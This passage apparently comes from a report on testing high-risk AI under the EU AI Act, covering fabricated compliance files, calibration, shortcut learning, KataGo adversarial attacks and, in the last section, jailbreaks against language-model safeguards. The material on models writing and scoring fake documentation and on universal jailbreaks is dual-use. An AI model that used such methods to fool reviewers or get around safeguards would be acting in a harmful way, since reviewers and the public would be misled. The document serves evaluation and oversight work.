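DeepDelver could identify the template because its wording repeated, but a language model can write a different file for every customer. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this for a legitimate purpose in *AIReg-Bench*. They wanted to measure how well language models judge compliance with the AI Act, but found almost no public technical documentation of real systems, so they had GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, write fictional documentation.

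The model first wrote overviews of fictional high-risk systems for eight uses, including hiring, exam proctoring and credit scoring. The researchers then gave it an overview and one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, logging, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It wrote a short plan setting out whether and how the system would breach that article. Finally, it turned each plan into an excerpt of technical documentation, producing 120 excerpts in total. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards violations.

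Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, assessed the excerpts, and three of them read each one. They rated from 1 to 5 how plausible it was that a large company would give such a document to its assessor. The median score was 4, meaning a high probability. They also rated, on a similar scale, how likely the system was to comply with the article. Of these 360 scores, 154 were 4 or 5 and 141 were 1 or 2.

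The experts often disagreed with each other. One excerpt about risk management for a credit-scoring system received a 1 and two 5s. The experts' overall agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low to support strong conclusions.

Ten language models then scored the same excerpts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, came closest to the experts, scoring within one point of their median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Some other models were too generous. OpenAI's o3 mini scored above the experts' median on 54% of the excerpts and below it on only 2%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but matched the experts less well on every other measure. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect match would show only that a model can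 read a document as these lawyers did. None of the excerpts described a real system, so the scores could not be right or wrong about how any system behaved.

If a cheap model can write a plausible file about nothing, a detailed and well-written file is weaker evidence that somebody did the work. Suppose that 80% of providers actually run the tests they report. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Nine in ten of those providers can write a convincing report, while only one in ten of the others can. A reviewer who reads a convincing report should then think it very likely that the tests took place:

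(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.72 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 97%

Now suppose that language models allow eight in ten of the others to write a convincing report too:

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.72 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 82%

The reviewer would have been 80% sure before opening the file, so reading it has added almost nothing.

A dishonest provider could have one model write the file and another score it, then revise the file until the score was high. If the reviewer relied on a similar model, the file might pass without anyone examining the system. Marino and colleagues did not test this, but they cite estimates that an assessment takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500 per system, which gives reviewers a reason to want automated help.

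This doesn't show that most real files are false, or that an invented one would pass a serious review. The experts read short excerpts, each about a single article, and weren't asked to pick out invented documents from a mix of invented and real ones. In a complete file, the accounts of the design, data, tests and monitoring have to agree with each other. A reviewer can also ask for a test's raw outputs, interview the engineer who ran it, or choose 50 of the test cases and watch the provider rerun them. These checks take more effort than reading the file, but much less than a new evaluation of the whole system.

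A file can be accurate even if a language model wrote it. An engineer who has run every test may use a model to write up the results, which may give the reviewer a clearer report.

### When an accurate record expires

A record that was true when written can mislead if the system has since changed. The AI Act addresses this by requiring a high-risk system to go through conformity assessment again after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

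In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) study an advisory chatbot that a company changed repeatedly, without any of the changes leading to a compliance review. They place the chatbot in the Act's high-risk category for assessing creditworthiness. When a customer asks a question, it searches 84,000 documents for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write the answer. Over six weeks the company rebuilt the retrieval index, the searchable version of the documents, three times, and the share of answers containing made-up information rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large. The company also edited the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each question, three times in eight weeks.

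The table applies the Act's definition to changes of this kind. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so no authority has had to interpret the definition in a real case, and the table's answers are based only on its wording.

| Change to the chatbot | New conformity assessment? |
| --- | --- |
| Staff correct a spelling mistake in the prompt | No. Compliance and purpose stay the same. |
| Staff rewrite the prompt so that the chatbot decides on loans, when the original assessment covered only advice | Yes. The intended purpose has changed. |
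| The company rebuilds the index as the original assessment planned, and errors stay within the stated limit | No. The provider planned the change and compliance is unaffected. |
| The company rebuilds the index in a way it had not planned, and errors rise above an acceptable level | Yes. The change affects compliance with the accuracy requirement. |
| The vendor replaces the language model, and the company reruns its tests with equally good results | Probably not, if the tests are thorough enough to show that compliance is unaffected. |
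| The vendor replaces the language model without warning, and the chatbot starts giving prohibited advice | Yes, if the failure means that the chatbot no longer meets the Act's requirements. |

Paul and Nandy write that rebuilding an index does not meet the threshold because the model's parameters stay the same. This is too strong, since the definition doesn't mention parameters. An unplanned rebuild counts if it makes the answers so unreliable that the chatbot stops complying. Elsewhere they claim only that such changes do not "clearly" meet the threshold, which is easier to defend. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number, so a provider and a regulator could disagree about whether 7.1% is still acceptable.

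The definition is also circular in practice, because a provider has to reassess the system if a change affects compliance but often cannot tell whether compliance has changed without testing the system again. A company that never repeats its tests may honestly believe that it has made no substantial modifications. The Act partly closes this gap by requiring providers to monitor their systems after release and correct any that no longer comply, whether or not a change was substantial. How well that works will depend on what they monitor. The chatbot's company had a person check 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, or about 0.4%.

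A vendor's update can be harder to catch than a change the company makes itself. If the vendor replaces a model but keeps the product name, the file still names the right product, but all its test results come from the old model. Under the Act's recitals, a change of software architecture may affect compliance, so a new model should at least prompt new tests.

Providers can reduce reassessments by planning for changes in advance. This is sensible for a weekly index rebuild with a fixed error limit, but a provider might describe its plans so vaguely that almost any change would seem to fit. Annex IV makes this harder by requiring a detailed description of pre-determined changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, so writing that "the model may change" shouldn't be enough.

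### Keeping the records current

The simplest remedy is to attach a version identifier to every test report. An engineer can create one by running the prompt, the index and the model's parameters through a function that produces a short code called a hash. Changing even one comma in those files will almost certainly change the hash. In Paul and Nandy's trial, comparing hashes caught the first index rebuild, while the company never updated its documentation. A hash can't show whether a change matters, because a corrected comma and a new index both produce a new code. If the model stays on the vendor's computers, the provider can't hash its parameters and has to trust the vendor's version numbers, but it can ask for a contract that keeps one version available for a fixed time.

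The running system could also generate records automatically. The chatbot chose its words partly at random, but the company did not log the setting that controlled how random they were. Two customers could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, and the records would not help explain why. If the log for each answer included the model version, the settings and the passages retrieved, an investigator could reconstruct what went into a bad answer. Thousands of such entries would be harder to invent consistently than a single written report. However, the provider usually controls the software that writes the log. Linking each entry to the previous one with a hash makes later edits detectable, but it doesn't stop the provider from recording something false.

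Continuous conformity assessment repeats the tests whenever the system changes, or on a schedule. In 2026 the European standards organisation ETSI published a framework for it, ETSI TS 104 008. Paul and Nandy note that the framework is not a harmonised standard and does not specify which changes to a language-model system should trigger a new assessment. Their own approach uses 43 automated checks tied to the Act's articles. Depending on how serious a warning sign is, the provider has to rerun its robustness tests within four hours, rerun them and have people review the risks within 48 hours, or repeat the full assessment.

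To decide whether a system still passes its robustness tests, they use a formula:

minimum pass rate = the higher of (floor) and (rate originally claimed − largest allowed drop)

Suppose the provider originally claimed that the chatbot resisted 95% of attacks, allowed a drop of three percentage points and set a floor of 90%. The minimum is 92%. If each update lowers the rate by one point, the chatbot fails after the fourth, at 91%. A company that compared each version only with the one before it would see four small drops and might never react. The provider can still make the test easier by claiming a lower rate at the start or choosing a weak benchmark for the floor. The checks record these numbers and the reasons for them, so an assessor can at least challenge them.

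Paul and Nandy tried the checks on the chatbot and on a system that writes marketing text. The checks reproduced all 12 issues that experts had found in a manual audit. For the chatbot, this took 18 hours of work instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing failures that the software had flagged. But Paul and Nandy designed the method themselves and reported results from only two systems, and their comparison can't reveal problems that both the software and the experts missed. They also warn that a pass covers only the criteria that somebody has encoded. If the original tests never included the conditions in which a system fails, rerunning them after every update will keep producing the same reassuring result.

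## Accurate records that miss brittle decision logic

Accurate, up-to-date records can still be based on measurements of the wrong things. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) describe taking a facial emotion recogniser through certification against published criteria. Nobody had an obvious motive to hide anything, and they reported the system's bad results along with the good ones and put the code online. Any doubts that remain after the system passed are therefore unlikely to come from false or outdated evidence.

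The recogniser belongs to RIOT, an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer. A webcam photographs the viewer's face at intervals, and a neural network labels the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise. How the film continues depends on the label. A wrong label does little harm here, but emotion recognition is still on the AI Act's high-risk list.

The criteria come from *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS in the form of a long questionnaire. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. In each area, the applicant rates the possible harm, sets and justifies targets, and documents whether the system meets them. The catalogue predates the final AI Act and isn't a harmonised standard, so passing it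 gives no presumption of conformity.

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) describes the same three researchers' earlier attempt to certify RIOT's original software. Its developers had stopped maintaining it, so the researchers worked mostly from the code and from old articles and videos about the project. They concluded that the software's reliability could be certified with better testing and documentation, but that its fairness could not be certified without major improvements.

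They then rebuilt the network so they could change it. This baseline network labelled 53.88% of the validation images correctly. Random guessing among four emotions would get about 25%, and always answering "calm", the most common label in the main dataset, would get about 31%. The baseline had therefore learned something, but it mislabelled nearly half the images.

Further testing showed that the network's confidence in its answers was only about 27% and that the entropy of its outputs, a measure of how evenly they were spread, was 1.38. The accuracy records had not included either figure.

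### What 27% confidence means

A network like this one gives each emotion a raw score. A formula called softmax usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

output for an emotion = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all four emotions)

The answer is the emotion with the largest output, and that output is the confidence. The confidence cannot fall below 25%, which is the output for each emotion when all four scores are equal, so a confidence of 27% is close to the minimum.

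Entropy combines all four outputs, p₁ to p₄:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

Entropy is 0 when one output is 100%, and about 0.94 when the outputs are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. It reaches its maximum, ln 4 ≈ 1.386, when all four outputs are 25%. The baseline's entropy was 1.38, so its outputs were almost equal.

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the baseline was severely uncertain and unreliable, and that its accuracy figures had hidden this. This is their main example of a fault that testing can reveal and documents can miss. But the numbers can also be read differently. If 27% had been a realistic estimate of the baseline's chance of being right, it would have labelled about 27 of every 100 images correctly, but it labelled about 54 correctly.

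A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with 80% confidence each, of which about 80 should be correct. To measure how far a model falls short of this, they sort its predictions into groups by confidence and calculate:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of predictions) × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|

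If all the baseline's predictions had a confidence close to 27%, they would fall into a single group, and the calibration error would be about 54 − 27 = 27 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of 0. The baseline's confidence was therefore far too low, but its answers were still 54% accurate.

The way the researchers trained the baseline could explain this. During training, a network adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are. The baseline used cosine proximity loss, which compares the direction of the four raw scores, taken as a vector, with the direction of the correct answer. It ignores how large the scores are. Suppose the network gives the correct emotion a score of 0.1 and the others 0. The direction is perfect, so training has nothing left to correct, but softmax gives:

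e^0.1 ÷ (e^0.1 + 3) = 1.105 ÷ 4.105 ≈ 27%

The entropy of these outputs is about 1.385, also close to the reported figure. A network could label every image correctly and still have a confidence of 27%. *AdaCos* (2019) describes a similar problem in face recognition, where a scaling factor that is too small prevents networks from reaching a high probability, however clear the answer is. Those networks use a different loss, so the comparison is only an analogy. Autischer and colleagues don't explain how they calculated confidence, so the training loss is a likely explanation but not an established one.

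Confidence is also easy to change. Multiplying all the raw scores in this example by 12.6 would raise the confidence from 27% to 54%, and multiplying them by 24 would raise it to about 79%. The largest score would stay the largest, so the network would give the same answers. In a common repair called temperature scaling, engineers divide all the scores by one number, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on a separate set of images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not affect the network's accuracy.

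The baseline was still wrong 46% of the time, and its outputs might not have helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A tester could find out by rescaling the scores using some of the images and checking the rescaled scores on the rest. If answers with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time, and answers with 40% confidence about 40% of the time, the outputs would contain useful information. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that a network's built-in confidence is usually poorly calibrated, and their catalogue lists ways to measure and correct this. It also allows applicants to omit an uncertainty estimate if they justify doing so. Autischer and colleagues reported confidence and entropy, but no calibration error.

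The 27% also comes from the rebuilt network, not the original, whose documents the researchers had read for their first attempt. They treated the two as equivalent because they had matched the rebuilt network to the original's published results. But Autischer and colleagues listed 15,640 trainable parameters for the original, while the rebuilt baseline has about 1,700. The original may have had the same low confidence, but nobody has shown that it did.

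### A pass mark of 60%

The researchers then enlarged the network to more than 300,000 parameters, replaced the training loss with one that rewards high outputs for the correct label, and added a third collection of faces. They also trained the network on altered copies of the images, including dark or blurred copies and copies with parts of the face covered to imitate headscarves, caps and hair. The improved model scored 68.19% on its test images, above a minimum of 60%, and Autischer and colleagues concluded that it met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

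Under the catalogue, applicants set their own targets and justify them. Autischer and colleagues don't explain why they chose 60% rather than, say, 50% or 75%. The baseline would have failed a 60% minimum, so its recorded accuracy was enough to reject it once someone had set a minimum. In this respect, the original documentation lacked a decision about how accurate the system had to be, and no further test could supply that.

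The minimum also applied only to average accuracy. Accuracy was 45.61% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for everyone younger. The smallest group that could produce that 45.61% is 57 faces, with 26 correct. Even if the group was that small, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 33% to 58%, which is still below the minimum. Accuracy on blurred images was 54.89%, also below the minimum.

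Autischer and colleagues accept these results because older people are not the film's main audience, the researchers could not find more training images of them, and the installation's operators can keep the camera in focus. These arguments are reasonable for an art installation, and the researchers add that the age gap would have to be fixed before certification for other uses. But they also conclude that demographic gaps were acceptable "across all tested categories", which is hard to reconcile with a gap of more than 22 percentage points between age groups.

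The original datasets contained no information about age, gender or race, so the researchers used a second AI system, FairFace, to estimate these from the photographs. The reported accuracies of 62% for African-American faces and nearly 70% for Caucasian ones therefore depend partly on how FairFace sorted the faces. If it often put people in the wrong group, the published gap could be too small or too large.

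The researchers also chose the scope, assessing two of the catalogue's six areas and leaving out others for lack of time. In their first attempt, they had rated data protection as a medium risk, along with autonomy and control, the same level as reliability and fairness. The system processes live images of people's faces, so data protection was not an obvious area to skip.

If the improved model's 78.7% confidence is an average over the same test images as its accuracy figure, the model was overconfident by about 10 percentage points. Guo and colleagues found similar overconfidence in larger networks of the mid-2010s, although *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that some later types did much better. Autischer and colleagues treat the higher confidence and lower entropy as signs of reliability. But if an operator acts only on confident answers, the improved model's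 overconfidence would lead to too few manual checks, whereas the baseline's underconfidence would lead to too many.

Readers can spot all these weaknesses because the researchers published the figures. A customer who saw only the verdict that the system meets the requirements for reliability and fairness would have no reason to suspect that it misreads most older faces. When documents disclose this much, a reviewer should start with the results for each group and each test condition and treat the overall verdict as one party's interpretation of them.

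The process also improved the system. While answering the catalogue's fairness questions, the researchers noticed that they had no demographic data. They created some and found that most of the baseline's training faces were white and middle-aged or younger, so they changed the training images. The rise from 53.88% to 68.19% is probably mostly real given its size, although the two figures come from different sets of images and are not strictly comparable. Autischer and colleagues found that documentation written during development was easier to produce and closer to the system's actual properties.

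### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The robustness tests on the emotion recogniser used the same kinds of distortion that the researchers had added to its training images. The results are good evidence of how the model handles changes the researchers had thought of, but much weaker evidence of how it handles others. One unforeseen problem is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that happens to accompany the correct answer in the training data but does not reliably do so elsewhere.

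Ordinary testing often fails to catch brittle decision logic. Developers commonly split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. If a misleading cue runs through the whole dataset, it will help the model in the test as much as in training. Suppose most of a bank's successful applicants came through one recruitment agency that puts every CV into its own layout. A screening tool trained on past decisions might learn to favour that layout. It would score well on other CVs from the same years, then fail when the bank changed agencies.

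*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (John Zech and colleagues, 2018) describes neural networks trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health did. A network could therefore score well by identifying where an image came from. A network trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time, partly by using details such as the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right.

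The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. The pneumonia network scored 0.93 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.82 on images from a third, Indiana University.

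The network was still far better than chance in Indiana, so it had learned some real signs of disease as well as the shortcut. A file that reported 0.93 would have been accurate for the two original sources and misleading for almost any other hospital. The people who wrote it could have described the data, the metric and the test procedure truthfully without suspecting a problem. To find it, they would have needed either to test the network on images from elsewhere or to think of checking whether it could recognise the hospital.

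*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) stress-tested six newer models on 68 multiple-choice medical exam questions, replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the right diagnosis should choose the new option, but one that had learned which answers usually go with which symptoms might pick a familiar wrong one. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 38 for Llama 3.3, with the other four models in between.

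Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because doctors might also find it harder to reject every named diagnosis than to recognise the correct one. The sample is also small, at 68 questions. The large difference between models is more informative, since they all faced the same change. A hospital comparing two models by their original exam scores could easily have missed that difference.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu et al., 2025) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on medical questions that came with images. Without the images, the models still answered many questions correctly. This can be legitimate, because a written case history can contain enough information for a diagnosis. But most of the models also beat random guessing on questions selected because they should have required the image. Small changes, such as reordering the answer options, sometimes altered the models'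 answers too.

Models released since then may do better on both sets of tests. The tests are still useful because they take few resources to run and don't depend on how a model works inside. A reviewer can take a test that a developer has already reported, remove the information that should matter or change something that shouldn't matter, and run it again. If the score barely moves without the important information, or falls sharply after the irrelevant change, the original result needs another explanation. The comma test for the random hiring tool works the same way.

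### Amsterdam's welfare model

Careful developers can test a system well, correct the faults they find and still be surprised by how it behaves in use. From 2021, Amsterdam worked on Smart Check, a model to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. Guo and Geiger (2025) describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, an MIT Technology Review article that followed an investigation with the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

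City officials followed the emerging advice on responsible AI and spent heavily on the project, according to a summary of the investigation published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check lists three assessments, covering data protection, human rights and ethics. The officials also chose an explainable model, which let staff see how much each characteristic of an application added to its score.

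The city also tested the model for bias and found some. It revised the model and piloted it on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective enough and dropped it. The Algorithm Register lists September 2023 as the end date.

The explainable design did not prevent this. If a model gives extra weight to frequent changes of address, staff can see that, but they can't tell from the weight whether it will lead to more mistaken investigations of women than of men. That depends on who applies and on how often frequent movers in each group have broken the rules. The city had estimated this from past cases, and new applicants could differ from earlier ones.

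Amsterdam stopped the system because of the pilot's bad outcomes. An approval based only on the assessments and earlier tests would have let it go ahead. A supporter of the city's approach could still fairly call the process as a whole a success, because the city ran a limited trial, measured the outcomes and acted on them, as responsible developers should. The city also disclosed several versions of the model and data on its results, which allowed journalists to examine them.

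Dropping the model did not make the welfare checks fair either. The alternative was to rely on caseworkers, who may also be biased. To decide which was worse, the city would need the same measurements for both, such as how often each wrongly flagged women and men for investigation. Reviews of AI systems often lack this comparison. Without it, neither known faults nor excellent scores establish whether a model is better or worse than the procedure it would replace.

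### Why Article 15 is hard to test

Article 15 is the AI Act's main requirement on brittle or exploitable decision logic. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of its future training data. The article sets no metrics or minimum scores, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure these properties.

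*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can test for robustness in general. A tester first has to decide which aspect of performance should stay stable. A video filter for children may need to block everything harmful, even if it also blocks many harmless videos. A system that looks for shoplifters may need to catch as many as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. The tester then has to decide which changes the system should withstand, and how much performance it may lose.

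Small differences in these choices can produce entirely different tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the first, researchers tested a kidney cancer detector against six methods of deliberately altering images to cause errors. In the second, researchers trained a tuberculosis detector on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both groups could truthfully report that they had tested robustness, but neither study provides the kind of evidence the other does.

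Even the move from China to the United States changed the labels as well as the patients. The Chinese images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the American ones showed features associated with it, alongside other lung problems. A drop in performance could therefore come from differences in the populations, the machines or the labels. A reviewer needs to know the cause to judge whether the detector will work in a particular clinic.

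The improved emotion recogniser shows how much the choice of rule matters. The table shows how six possible rules apply to the published results, taking 68.19% as the accuracy before blurring.

| Possible rule | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average accuracy is at least 60% | Pass (68.19%) |
| Accuracy is at least 60% for every kind of distortion | Fail (54.89% for blur) |
| Accuracy is at least 60% for every distortion except blur, which operators can prevent | Pass (above 66%) |
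| Blur lowers accuracy by no more than 15 percentage points | Pass (13.3 points) |
| Blur lowers accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points | Fail (13.3 points) |
| Accuracy is at least 60% in every age group | Fail (45.61% for people aged 70 and over) |

A provider could defend any of these as a measure of an "appropriate" level. A provider that already knew the test results could easily choose a rule that gave a pass. Asking providers to record and justify their rule before testing would make this harder, although they could still run private tests first. It would also give reviewers specific assumptions to challenge, such as that the camera will always be in focus.

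Lawmakers had a good reason to leave the numbers out. The Act applies to exam grading, border control and medical devices, and no single minimum would suit them all. Lawmakers left the details to harmonised standards, but the one for robustness isn't finished. An international technical report that the European standards bodies have adopted defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests could establish. The report covers only neural networks, and providers still have to choose among the statistical, mathematical and experimental methods it describes.

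Tamponi and colleagues propose supplementing general standards with standards for particular fields. A standard for medical imaging could list the changes that matter, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients, and suggest suitable tests and limits for each. Providers would share experience through a public collection of methods that standards bodies update as technology changes. The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of general requirements, with additions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. General standards are quicker to write and easier to maintain, which matters because the first set is already late.

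More detailed standards would reduce the provider's freedom to choose an easy test, but developers could then train their systems on the changes the standards list. The emotion recogniser's scores for covered and darkened faces already have this weakness. An assessor could avoid this problem by collecting new data from a setting the developer has never used, such as CVs from another country for the bank's screening tool, and keeping the data secret until the test.

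## Systems that pass tests and are easy to exploit

Secret test data from a new setting can show how a system handles ordinary inputs that its developers never saw. An opponent, however, looks for the input that the system handles worst, and an average over sampled cases is poor evidence of how the system will handle that input. A passed review can therefore show safety only if the tests also cover this kind of hostile use.

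### Average cases and worst cases

Suppose the bank's CV-screening tool makes a serious mistake on 1 CV in 2,000, such as giving a top score to somebody plainly unqualified. Testers run 3,000 CVs through it, picked independently and at random from real applications. The chance that they see no serious mistake is:

(1 − 1/2,000)^3,000 ≈ 22%

More than one in five such tests would therefore produce a truthful report of a perfect result. If people then send the tool 10,000 random CVs, the chance that at least one produces a serious mistake is:

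1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%

By the statistical "rule of three," if n independent test cases produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n. This bound is the failure rate p at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For 3,000 CVs, the bound is 1 in 1,000, which is twice the tool's true failure rate. The advisory chatbot with the rebuilt index gave 12,000 answers a day, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 12 bad answers a day. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take three million cases without a failure.

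The rule also assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the test cases. That is reasonable for honest applicants, but attackers choose their inputs. A weakness might affect one ordinary CV in a billion and still work almost every time for somebody who knows about it. (A developer could even plant one deliberately, as a secret trigger that inspection can't find.)

An attacker who can see a system's score can change one part of the input, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat. The score helps them in the way that a click at each correct digit would help a thief open a combination lock. If the lock has four dials, a thief who tries its 10,000 combinations in random order will need about 5,000 attempts on average, but one who listens for the clicks can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 40. Once an attacker finds an input that works, other people can copy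 it without searching.

### KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free Go program published in 2019, plays far better than the best humans. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

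In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved it to stronger ones as it improved. The attacker could get the KataGo network's output for any position but could not see the network's parameters.

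The researchers' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with about 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version. By the rule of three, its true win rate against that version was below about 0.3%.

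That result would have looked excellent in a test report, but it held only against this attacker. The researchers trained a new one against the repaired program, and it won all 1,048 games it played against KataGo with search turned off. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a trick now known as the cyclic attack.

Search helped KataGo only a little. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at that setting. At 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so an operator watching that estimate would have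 had almost no warning.

The attacker played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. A directed search found a fault that years of ordinary play, which worked like a very large random test, had missed.

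### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, the KataGo team began running 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The existing attacker soon won almost no games. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo faced a new version of the attack each time. In the other, they trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They chose it because KataGo's network builds its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The table combines their results with one from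 *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Repaired program | New attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more of them | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last attacker from those rounds | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
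| Program with a vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The results for the nine-round version show how much a reported success rate depends on the test. A test using only the separately trained attacker, at 4,096 visits, would have suggested that the repair had almost worked. At 512 visits, the same attacker won most of its games, although its training had used less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. The other attacker's training used 26% of that amount, and it still won often at 65,536 visits.

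KataGo's developer, commenting on a *Beyond the Board* post, objected that some of these supposedly different attacks exploit the same cyclic weakness. Tseng and colleagues agree that most of them belong to one class. The exception is a "gift attack", in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version. The experiments therefore show one fault that persisted after repair and at least one other, which is weaker evidence than a long list of unrelated faults would be. But everyone involved knew about the persistent fault, the repaired programs had trained on many examples of it, and a novice can learn to avoid it from a short explanation.

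The repairs did increase the compute needed for attacks, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later combined the two types of network and cut the cyclic attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. This result is hard to interpret because they measured it on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had already published, and earlier repairs had also done well against old attacks before losing to new ones. The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so these win rates may not apply to the current program.

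### Safeguards on language models

Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add separate software to detect harmful conversations. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests, so an attacker only has to find it once.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has examined. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, adds that the jailbroken models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

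The Institute also found progress in safeguards. It tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological weapons and other biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older model's safeguards with an attack that was already public. Breaking the newer model's safeguards required a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer. It also cautions that getting an answer from a model doesn't show how great the danger is, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

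Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's attack team, calls the time needed a "pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). That time depends on how skilled the testers are and which attacks they already know. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

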